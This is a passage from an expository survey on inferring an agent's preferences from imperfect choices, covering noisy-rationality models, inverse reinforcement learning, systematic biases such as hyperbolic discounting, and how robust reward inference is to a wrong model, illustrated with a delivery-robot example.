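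Lipman avoids these problems by deriving the impossible states from the agent's preferences. He starts with the ordinary states and acts. He treats pieces of information as statements, so that two logically equivalent statements can affect the agent differently. He then looks at how the agent's preferences change when it receives different consistent sets of statements. If the agent does not act as though one statement implies another, the representation includes a state in which the first is true and the second is false. The person who takes the $100 must think it possible that the box is empty, so the representation includes a state in which the box is empty. Under weak conditions, the agent then maximises expected utility over the enlarged set of states.

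This gives us another way to describe the robot whose three-turn search never finds the five-turn alley route on its map. Savage's theorem would lead us to say that the robot prefers the canal road. In a representation like Lipman's, it prefers short trips but treats an impossible state as possible, one in which the map is correct and the route does not exist. We could test this description by reading the five turns out to the robot. The map already implies them, so if the robot then takes the alley, it had missed a consequence of what it knew.

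GPT-3.5's sensitivity to how prices are worded may be a similar failure, since the two wordings are logically equivalent. But Lipman's account covers only agents that do not recognise the equivalence, not those that recognise it and still react differently. We could first ask a language model to convert one set of prices into the other, then see whether its choices still differ.

Some economists object that models of limited reasoning require the agent to solve a harder problem than the one it could not solve, and keeping track of impossible states sounds like an example. Lipman replies that the states are only part of our description of what the agent manages to do, so it makes no sense to ask how the agent keeps track of them. That answers the objection, but it also means that his theorem is no better than Savage's at showing what goes on inside the agent, such as whether hearing the directions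 changed the robot's beliefs or its tastes.

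## Fitting a model of noisy choice

Savage's theorem assigns no utilities to an agent that violates his axioms even once. A model of noisy choice allows for occasional errors, so an observer can still estimate the agent's utilities, using the frequency of errors as evidence. But the observer has to assume how errors depend on preferences, and that assumption can be wrong.

### The choice rule

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, the rule that MacDermott and colleagues use for single decisions:

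P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(a′))

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied most of this formula in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. It follows, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain, that we can give each option a positive number for its desirability, and that the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total. Making desirability an exponential function of utility gives the rule above. For any two options, the rule implies

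ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β × (u(a) − u(b))

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. When there are only two options, statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Developers of language models often fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers.

In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from a random utility model, in which the agent adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those above, and a larger β means smaller disturbances. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) uses this form to estimate an agent's utility function together with the scale of its errors.

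The disturbances can also be factors the observer doesn't see, rather than mistakes by the agent. If bins block the alley one morning in eight and the observer doesn't know about them, the robot's choices will look noisy even though it takes the better road every day. The formula is the same in both cases, so a good fit does not show that the agent makes mistakes.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a random-utility model in 1927, with normally distributed disturbances. If each disturbance has a standard deviation of 1/β, the probability of choosing a over b is Φ(β × (u(a) − u(b)) / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The normal and logistic forms are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 250,249 judgements about which of two photographed faces was older. The logistic form ordered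 79.20% of pairs correctly and the normal form 79.17%.

The logistic and normal forms differ more in their predictions about rare errors. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two options 88% of the time. If the gap in utility were three times as large, the logistic form would predict one error in about 400 choices, and the normal form one in about 4,700. An auditor looking for rare failures should therefore not rely on either form to extrapolate from common failures.

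### Estimating utilities from how often the robot errs

Suppose that a dispatcher offers the robot two roads at a time. It takes the alley (A) over the canal road (B) on 88% of trips, and the canal road over a ring road (C) on 73%. If we set β to 1, the log-odds give the gaps in utility:

- A over B: ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, or about 2
- B over C: ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, or about 1

The gap between A and C should then be about 3, so the robot should choose the alley over the ring road with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. We can test this because we have not yet used any choices between those two roads.

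If the robot takes the alley over the ring road on 80% of trips, the log-odds are 1.4 instead of the predicted 3. With 100 trips for each pair of roads, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence against the model. With ten trips for each pair, it is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Switching to normally distributed errors would not help, since the model would then predict 96%.

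A fitting algorithm would still return utilities. If we give it all three frequencies with equal weight, the most likely gaps are about 1.4 and 0.6:

| Choice | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 80% |
| B over C | 73% | 65% |
| A over C | 80% | 88% |

Every prediction is wrong by eight percentage points, and this can't be detected from the utilities alone. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real comparisons may violate the Bradley–Terry model, and that when they do, it is unclear what fitting the model recovers.

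One possible cause is that the choices come from several agents with different preferences. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies populations in which each person has their own ranking. Suppose the data come from a fleet of 100 robots that never make mistakes. If 61 rank the roads A > B > C, 20 rank them C > A > B, 12 rank them B > A > C, and 7 rank them A > C > B, the fleet will produce exactly the observed 88%, 73% and 80%. Fitting a single set of utilities with noise would treat this fleet as one robot that makes mistakes, so it is worth separating the data by agent before fitting anything.

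### Separating the rationality parameter from the size of utilities

We set β to 1 above because the choices do not determine it. If the alley saves three minutes over the canal road and the robot cares only about time, a log-odds of 2 fits a β of 0.67 when we measure utility in minutes and 40 when we measure it in hours. It also fits a robot that cares twice as much about each minute and has half the β. As Shejole and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by c and dividing every β by c leaves the probability of the data unchanged. They fix the scale by convention, giving the rewards a mean of zero and a root mean square of one.

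The same is true when c is −1, which reverses the signs of both the rewards and β. This is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a sensible explanation and its negation. Most researchers remove it by assuming β is positive.

The convention is harmless if we only want to predict choices of the same kind. But we cannot tell from a robot's choices alone whether it is nearly indifferent between two roads or cares a great deal and often makes mistakes. That difference matters in bargaining, or when someone must decide whose preferences to give more weight.

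Comparing several choosers gives us some of the missing information. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, show that if the choosers share utilities, their choices determine the ratios between their rationality parameters (β). If one robot takes the alley over the canal road on 88% of trips and another does so on 73%, the first robot's β is about twice the second's. We still can't say whether the two parameters are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. And if the robots don't share utilities, the first may instead care more about time.

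Yamagata and colleagues also find that assuming that all agents are equally rational makes the estimated utilities less accurate. Suppose we learned about A and B from the careful robot and about B and C from the careless one. With a single β, the utility gap between A and B would look twice as large as that between B and C. But if the careful robot's β is twice the careless one's, the two gaps are equal.

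Giving each chooser a separate β helps more when the choosers differ more. In the face data, collected from 4,091 crowdworkers, it raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.20%, but the original researchers had already removed unreliable workers. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce, models with a separate β for each worker held up best, while the plain Bradley–Terry model became much less accurate.

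We could settle the scale by measuring either quantity independently. For instance, we could estimate β from tasks where we already know what each outcome is worth to the agent. Crowdsourcing platforms do something similar when they test workers on questions with known answers. The estimate of β applies to the choices we want to interpret only if the agent is equally careful in both settings.

### Noise in each action or in the whole route

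A trip involves many choices, so the modeller has to decide what the noise applies to. One option is to apply it to the choice at each corner. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assume that the agent takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(α × Q*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on, and α plays the role of β. They start with a prior probability for each reward function and update it using the observed actions.

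For example, suppose the robot values either the alley 2 more than the canal road or the canal road 1 more than the alley, and we think these equally likely. We set α to 1 and see the robot take the alley twice and the canal road once. The first reward function gives these choices a probability of 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.093, and the second gives them 0.27² × 0.73 = 0.053. The probability of the first therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If we had assumed that the robot was optimal, its mixed choices would have ruled out both reward functions.

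Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated agents whose errors did not follow its formula. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were still substantially closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour. The method assumes that the agent's policy stays the same, so it would not suit a robot that was still exploring.

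The modeller must also decide whether to assume that the agent allows for its own future errors. Q* assumes that the agent will act optimally after its next action, so a robot that valued actions this way would not avoid a towpath where one later slip would put it in the canal. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) instead calculates values on the assumption that later choices will also be noisy, which would make the robot more cautious.

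The alternative is to apply noise to complete routes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe each route by features such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They consider the probability distributions over routes that have the same average features as the observed trips, and choose the one with the highest entropy, for the same reason as MacDermott and colleagues. A route's probability is then proportional to exp(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the route's features. The weights that match the averages also make the observed trips most likely.

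The two approaches can disagree even when every route is equally good. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths between two places, two of which share their first step. Noise over whole paths gives each path a probability of 1/3, while noise at each step gives 1/2 to the path that branches off alone and 1/4 to each of the others. With noise at each step, the probabilities also change for the return journey, because the paths branch in different places. Ziebart and colleagues also object that the best policy may not be the most probable one when noise applies at each step.

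They compared the approaches on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted each model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest, given each trip's start and destination.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
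| Noise at each step | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Noise over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model with noise over whole routes did best, but most of the improvement over the fastest-route baseline came from learning the drivers' preferences, which both noisy models did.

The original route-level method is less suitable when chance affects the outcome. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour and weights each action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes. For the robot that thinks the gate is as likely to be open as locked, with a reward of −1 a minute, the alley's average is 0.5 × e⁻⁶ + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁷, about ten times the canal road's e⁻⁹. The model therefore predicts that the robot will take the alley 91% of the time, although its expected reward there is −11.5, against −9 on the canal road. With β at 1 and noise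 applied to expected rewards, the prediction would be 8%. Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, avoids this problem by preventing choices from depending on outcomes that the agent cannot yet know.

### Summed reward or regret

Researchers often learn rewards from people who watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The usual model applies the logistic rule to the reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this ignores where the clip begins and ends. They propose using the clip's regret instead. If outcomes do not depend on chance, this is

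V*(start) − [reward during the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the highest total reward available from a given state. Take two clips of the robot, each two minutes long, with a reward of −1 a minute. Both start six minutes from the shop. In one, the robot drives towards the shop and ends four minutes away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. In the other, it drives away and ends eight minutes from the shop, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The robot collects −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts that viewers will be split evenly. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the clip in which it drives towards the shop.

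Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that the usual model does not guarantee this when the comparisons contain no noise, when routes can vary in length, or when each clip shows only one step. In a grid world, the regret model predicted people's preferences better, and agents trained on the rewards learned with it tended to perform better.

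The regret model assumes that viewers can recognise good decisions, which a novice watching chess might not be able to do. It also assumes that they judge decisions by their quality rather than by how they turned out. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has collected a large reward but made a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard, depending on how researchers train them and word the question, so researchers should tell viewers which standard to use.

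### Whether the rationality parameter can vary

The simplest approach is to hold β constant and let the scale of the utilities vary. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which models users' choices between language-model personas, sets β to 1 and estimates the typical size of utilities from separate data. Fitting β is worthwhile only if something else fixes the scale of utility, such as a convention or a shared set of utilities.

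A constant β implies that the agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If every reward is ten times as large, the gaps between rewards are too, and a robot that chose correctly 73% of the time would now do so more than 99.9% of the time. This is plausible if the robot can use more computing time for important deliveries, but not if its errors come from a worn wheel, which pulls just as often however urgent the parcel is. We could tell which kind of noise is present by raising the stakes and counting errors.

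Noise can also depend on the kind of question. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) models evaluators with one noise term for choosing between two items and another for rating a single item thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The noise in ratings includes uncertainty about how good an item must be to deserve a thumbs-up, which doesn't arise in a comparison.

But the model is too flexible if β can vary freely. We could explain the robot's 80% by supposing that its β was 0.46 when it chose between the alley and the ring road and 1 otherwise. With a separate β for every pair of roads, however, the model would fit any frequencies consistent with a single ranking. We should let β vary only when we have independent grounds for it, such as a shorter time limit for some choices.

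### Duplicate options

Luce's axiom has implausible consequences when some options are nearly the same. Bobu and colleagues describe a choice between two equally good paths, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. Under the axiom, each has a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths on the right that are nearly identical to the existing one, there are four equally good options, and the probability of going left falls to 0.25. The agent's view of left and right has not changed, so an observer using this model would draw the wrong conclusion about the agent's preferences from its choice.

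Their repair, which they call LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ similarity to each available path

If the three paths on the right count as identical, each has a weight of 1/3 and the path on the left has a weight of 1, so the probability of going left stays at 0.5.

An experiment tested the two models on people recruited online. In a control group that saw one path on each side, 47.5% chose left. Based on this figure, the standard model predicted that 23% would choose left when there were three paths on the right, while LESS predicted no change. In a second group of 37 people, who saw three paths on the right, 41% chose left. This differed significantly from the standard model's prediction but not from LESS's. The group was too small to show that LESS is exactly right, and people also favoured one of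 the three paths on the right over the other two, which neither model predicted.

Similar options affect what an observer infers as well as what it predicts. If a person demonstrates a path that resembles many other good ones, the standard model gives that path a low probability under every reward function that favours it. The observer therefore learns too little from it, and too much from a path with few neighbours. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the standard model when the researchers compared a single demonstration with small random samples of other paths. The standard model was more consistent when they combined all 12 demonstrations. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so neither result shows which model was more accurate.

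LESS also requires the modeller to decide what makes two options similar. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, if we count the two paths that share a first step as duplicates, LESS gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same ones they criticise. If those two paths separate right after that step and pass through different parts of town, 1/3 each seems more reasonable.

The same problem arises when an agent compares sets of options. Cai and Zheng use a version of Luce's rule in which the chance of preferring one set of answers to another depends on the total of exp(reward) in each. Taken literally, this rule implies that someone would prefer two copies of an answer to one copy two-thirds of the time. The menu can also affect a choice when it contains no duplicates. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues note that people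 evaluate options by contrasting them with each other, which makes their choices hard to model accurately.

### Why errors can be informative

An agent that never errs reveals which option it likes best but not by how much. If the robot takes the alley over the canal road on every trip, the log-odds are infinite, and any positive gap in utility fits as long as β is large enough. Researchers often add a penalty on large utilities to keep the estimates finite. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* uses a penalty that would produce a gap of about 2.65 between two options if the agent always chose the same one, but the size of that gap would come from the penalty rather than from the agent.

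Chan and colleagues prove that noise can remove this limitation. In their example, one action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to n, and the other gives 0. An optimal agent always takes the first action, so its behaviour gives no information about θ. A noisily rational agent takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × θ)). If β is 1, this probability is 73% when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Each value of θ produces a different policy, so an observer who knows β and the whole policy can identify θ exactly, however large n is.

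In practice, we see only a limited number of choices, and the advantage shrinks as θ grows. If β is 1, the agent errs about once in 8,100 choices when θ is 9 and once in 22,000 when θ is 10, so telling these two values apart would take tens of thousands of observations. Too much noise also hides θ, since an agent with a β of 0 chooses at random regardless of what it wants. Noise is most useful when the agent errs often enough for us to compare error rates but still clearly favours the better option.

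Chan and colleagues also simulated agents in 20 small random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They gave the observer the correct model of each agent's errors. After 30 steps, a noisily rational agent with a β of 10 had revealed more about its rewards than an optimal agent. Most of the agents with systematic biases also revealed more than the optimal agent when the bias was at the right strength. The most informative agent was moderately optimistic about chance events.

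Errors other than random noise can help an observer infer an agent's preferences. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with other traffic, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the car placed on speed. When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged between the other cars in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing. A car that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its weight on speed was high, which let the observer distinguish that weight from the others. Planning three steps ahead gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the weight.

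An optimal agent can reveal as much as one that makes mistakes if we can change the options it is given. For example, Amin and Singh's gambles measure how much better one outcome is than another for an optimal agent. Errors are most useful when we can only observe the agent in one environment, as is often the case with recorded behaviour.

Even then, the observer needs to know β. If we see the robot take the better road 88% of the time in Chan and colleagues' example, θ could be 2 with a β of 1, or 1 with a β of 2. We can infer from the errors only how much worse the other road is relative to the noise in the robot's choices.

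## Modelling systematic mistakes and the cost of a wrong model

A noisily rational agent makes mistakes at random, so it still chooses its best option more often than any other. A biased agent makes the same mistake every time, so if the observer's model leaves out the bias, more data will make the observer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

### Why a bias is not noise

Suppose a person values a payment by dividing it by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days until it arrives. This is hyperbolic discounting, which fits people's behaviour better than the exponential discounting that most IRL assumes, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

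| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Person takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |

The two payments are equally attractive when the first is five days away, and the person's ranking always reverses at that point.

Exponential discounting favours the $110 in both choices if the daily discount factor is above 100/110 (about 0.909), and the $100 in both if it is below that. An observer who assumes exponential discounting therefore has to treat one of the choices as noise.

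Suppose the observer sees each choice equally often and sets the discount factor to 0.99 in advance. Under the model, waiting is then worth 8.9 more than not waiting in the first choice and 6.6 more in the second. The person waits only in the second, and the best-fitting β is 0. The observer concludes that the person chooses at random, although they have always answered each question the same way.

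Fitting the discount factor as well leads to a different mistake. With a factor of 0.8, the model correctly predicts that the person will take $100 now. But at that factor a dollar in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today, so the model predicts that the person is about equally likely to pick either option in the second choice. The observer concludes that the person hardly cares about anything a month away. An assistant relying on this model would accept $50 today on the person's behalf instead of $1,000 in 30 days. The person would rather wait, because they value the $1,000 at 1,000/7, or about $143.

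A hyperbolic model with little noise predicts both choices almost perfectly, while the exponential model can at best predict one and give the other a probability of one half. Each pair of choices is therefore about twice as likely under the hyperbolic model. After ten pairs, the evidence favours the hyperbolic model by a factor of about 1,000.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. With any other kind, we also have to decide how the agent handles its own future changes of mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). If the person divides each reward by 1 + the number of steps until it arrives, the whole plan is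 worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

A naive person does not foresee this, so they buy the membership and never use it. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy one. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships and that the sophisticated one does not want the benefits of exercise. Offering the sophisticated person a deposit of 2, which they would lose by going home, could correct the second conclusion. They would accept, because exercising would then be better than going home and the plan would be worth 1 again.

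### Explicit biases and false beliefs

One solution is to include particular biases in the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled hyperbolic discounting, in both naive and sophisticated agents, and false beliefs. Their observer updates its probabilities as Ramachandran and Amir's does, but assigns them to combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases instead of to reward functions alone.

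For example, suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to prefer short trips or wide pavements, and there is a 20% chance that it wrongly believes the alley gate is locked. It takes the canal road. A robot that prefers wide pavements would always take that road, and one that prefers short trips would take it only if it had the false belief. The probability that the robot prefers wide pavements is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. An observer who assumed the robot's beliefs were correct would be certain that it prefers wide pavements.

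Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's and found that people also seemed to allow for false beliefs and temptation. But people may misjudge an unfamiliar agent.

An agent can also have false beliefs about what its actions do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who steers a robotic arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar. The robot can then infer the wrong goal. The paper cites experiments in which estimating the person's mistaken idea of the controls made the inferred rewards more accurate.

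An explicit model is useful only if it includes the right type of bias, but it may not need the right strength. When Chan and colleagues assumed noisy rationality for simulated agents with other biases, their inferences became much worse, both in random environments and in the driving simulation. Assuming the correct type of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. In one case, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness for a short-sighted agent helped. The researchers knew which type of bias to assume because they had simulated the agents, but an observer of a real agent may not know this.

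### Limited computation

A bias can also come from running out of time to think. Suppose two shortcuts each save the robot three minutes, but one needs a single turn and the other needs five. If the robot searches only three turns ahead, it will always take the first shortcut and never the second. A noisily rational model predicts the same error rate for both, since they save the same time. If the robot meets both equally often, the model fits best when it assumes the robot doesn't care about time.

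Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead assume that the agent runs a planning algorithm that improves its answer step by step and stops after an unknown number of steps. They infer this number, the inference budget, together with the agent's goal. They tested the method on routes through mazes, what people meant by their words, and moves in human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as noisy rationality, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and task difficulty.

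When an agent plans only a few steps ahead, we still have to decide whether it is unable to look further or uninterested in what happens later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* treats bounded planning as a kind of discounting, in which rewards count fully for a fixed number of steps and not at all afterwards. A robot that can't look further ahead could therefore make the same choices as one that doesn't care about later rewards. Giving both robots more computing power would change only the first one's behaviour.

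Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, represent limits on computation as costs. In their approach, called inverse bounded rational control, an agent pays a cost for departing from its default way of acting, its default view of the environment, or its default way of updating beliefs. The first cost already shows how a habit can hide a preference. If α is the size of that cost, the agent's choice probabilities are

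P(a) ∝ default(a) × exp(u(a)/α)

Suppose the robot takes the canal road 90% of the time by default, and the alley is better by 2. If α is 1, the odds that it takes the alley are (0.1/0.9) × e², or 0.82, a probability of 45%. An observer who assumed the robot was noisily rational would infer that it slightly prefers the canal road. With equal default probabilities, the formula becomes ordinary noisy rationality with β = 1/α.

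Inverse decision modelling is a framework that includes most standard methods of imitation learning and IRL as special cases. The observer chooses which features of the agent to assume and which to learn. For example, an auditor who knows what a robot's designers wanted could assume that utility function and measure how the robot falls short of it. This avoids confusing preferences with mistakes, but only because the auditor has already decided what the robot's preferences should be. The method also returns the closest behaviour its model can produce, even when that behaviour is a poor fit.

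### Planners learned from data

We could try to learn the planner from examples instead of choosing a bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents and used it to infer their rewards. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across many similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or an agent that was close to optimal, because if the planner is unrestricted, any reward function can explain the agent's behaviour.

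Their results were mixed. Learning the planner could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was only an approximate planner, and this introduced errors much larger than the benefit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as showing that learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps has significant practical difficulties. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but the method would still need some known rewards or another assumption about competence.

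### What it means for a model to be robust

None of these models is likely to be exactly right, so we need to know how wrong a model can be before it misleads us. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this with unlimited data. The observer assumes a planner f, but the agent's real planner is g. The agent has the reward function R\* and behaves according to the policy g(R\*). The observer then finds a reward function R that would explain this policy under the assumed planner:

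f(R) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to g if every R that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. Skalse and Abate also require that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct and can produce every policy that g can. Under their weaker standard of equivalence, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

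The assumption that the agent is optimal is not robust to any error under either standard. It fails the stronger one even when it is true, because optimal behaviour does not show how the agent ranks the alternatives it rejects. It fails the weaker one if the agent acts suboptimally in even one state, because the observer treats whatever the agent does as optimal and so infers a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

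Noisy rationality is much more robust under the weaker standard. It recovers the right optimal policies for any agent that, in every state, takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, even if the agent's errors do not follow the usual formula. Suppose that the robot takes the alley on 50% of trips, the ring road on 30% and the canal road on 20%. It prefers the canal road to the ring road but confuses the two. The observer correctly infers that the alley is best, but ranks the other two roads in the wrong order.

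Under the stronger standard, noisy rationality tolerates errors of any size in β, but no other errors. As long as β is the same in every state, a wrong value only rescales the inferred utilities, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The maximum causal entropy model similarly tolerates only errors in the weight it puts on randomness, which can also be of any size.

### Errors in the discount rate and the environment

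The 2023 paper also proves that the standard models are not robust to any error in the discount rate or in the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another). However, it counts a model as robust only if the inferred ranking is exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in either would lead to a similar ranking.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is not guaranteed. They replace exact equivalence between reward functions with a distance. Before comparing two reward functions, they remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies and scale the rewards to a standard size. They do this because the raw difference between rewards can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the ranking the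 same, and reversing the sign of very small rewards reverses the ranking with little change in the numbers. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Any reward function that ranks policies at all is 0.5 away from one that is indifferent between them. The distance also puts an upper limit on how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward function instead of the other.

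They prove that no error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, is safe enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. To see why for the discount rate, suppose that the robot can go directly to the shop or stop at a bridge on the way. Two reward functions give the following values, where the last two columns are the total for the route over the bridge:

| | Direct | To the bridge | Bridge to shop | Total at 0.8 | Total at 0.801 |
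|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4.005 |
| Second reward function | 5 | −800 | 1,005 | 4 | 5.005 |

Suppose the robot has the first reward function and a discount factor of 0.801 per step. It goes directly to the shop, because that is worth 5 and the bridge route is worth only 4.005. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.8 cannot tell the two reward functions apart, since both make the bridge route worth 4. But at the robot's real discount factor, the second reward function makes the bridge route better, so an assistant that inferred it would send the robot over the bridge.

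The example also shows a weakness of the theorem as a guide to practice. The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger the rewards at the bridge have to be, and an algorithm that prefers small rewards would reject −800 and 1,005. The theorem applies when every reward function is possible, and a model counts as not robust if it fails in even one case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. It is hard to do this without also excluding the agent's real reward function.

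Errors about the environment cause a similar problem when rewards depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose the gate is open on 60% of days and the robot knows this, but the observer thinks it is open on 50%. With a reward of −6 for an open gate and −17 for a locked one, the alley is worth −11.5 to the robot in the observer's model. Rewards of 2 and −25 also give −11.5. The canal road is worth −9, so both pairs of rewards explain why the robot takes it. But at the true probability of 60%, the alley is worth −10.4 with the first pair and −8.8 with the second, which is better than the canal road.

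In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, two reward functions are equivalent on a slippery grid but opposite on a grid where the agent always moves as intended. An observer who was wrong about whether the grid was slippery could infer that an agent wanted to go left when it wanted to go right. The same error can arise when the agent has a false belief about its environment, since its behaviour then depends on the environment it imagines. The example relies on shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action, which is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and the action.

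### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that always predicting nearly the right policy is enough to make a model safe only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model, including noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy, meets this condition under the distance they use.

When an agent is nearly indifferent between two options, a small error in estimating its policy can reverse the inferred preference. If β is 1 and the alley is better by 0.01, the robot takes it on 50.25% of trips. If the canal road is better by 0.01, the robot takes the alley on 49.75% of trips. The two reward functions rank the roads in opposite orders, but the policies differ by only half a percentage point. An estimate from a limited number of trips could easily be wrong by that much, even if the observer's model was correct.

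To avoid this problem, the differences in reward that affect the robot's choices have to be large. Requiring the rewards themselves to be large is not enough, because large rewards that cancel, like those at the bridge, would leave the robot just as close to indifferent. If the robot always preferred one road by at least 1, it would take the better road at least 73% of the time, and an error of half a percentage point could not reverse the inferred ranking. When the robot is nearly indifferent, a wrong ranking also does less harm than the distance suggests, because it doesn't matter much to the robot which road we choose for it.

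### How far reward errors follow model errors

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the agent's actions under its real policy and under the assumed one. They measure the error in the inferred rewards by the squared distance between the true parameters θ\* and the inferred parameters θ̃.

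Their first result is still negative. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is an agent whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose parameters are inferred with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the proof changes the agent's probabilities only at the exact actions that appear in the data. A driver, for example, would have to be much more likely to turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees than by 12.2 or 12.4, and people do not drive like that.

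To rule out such agents, Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less preferred as a parameter increases cannot become more preferred again. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them choose vanilla. They then prove that

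average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

For example, suppose a noisily rational model predicts that the robot will take the alley 88% of the time when the gap in utility is 2, but the robot takes it only 85% of the time. The divergence is about 0.004. If we allow gaps of up to 3 and the robot's real choice probabilities are curved at least as much as the model's, c is about 0.045, and the bound allows an error of about 0.4 in the inferred gap. The actual error is 0.27, because the model infers a gap of 1.73, the log-odds for 85%, instead of 2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error falls by only about 30%.

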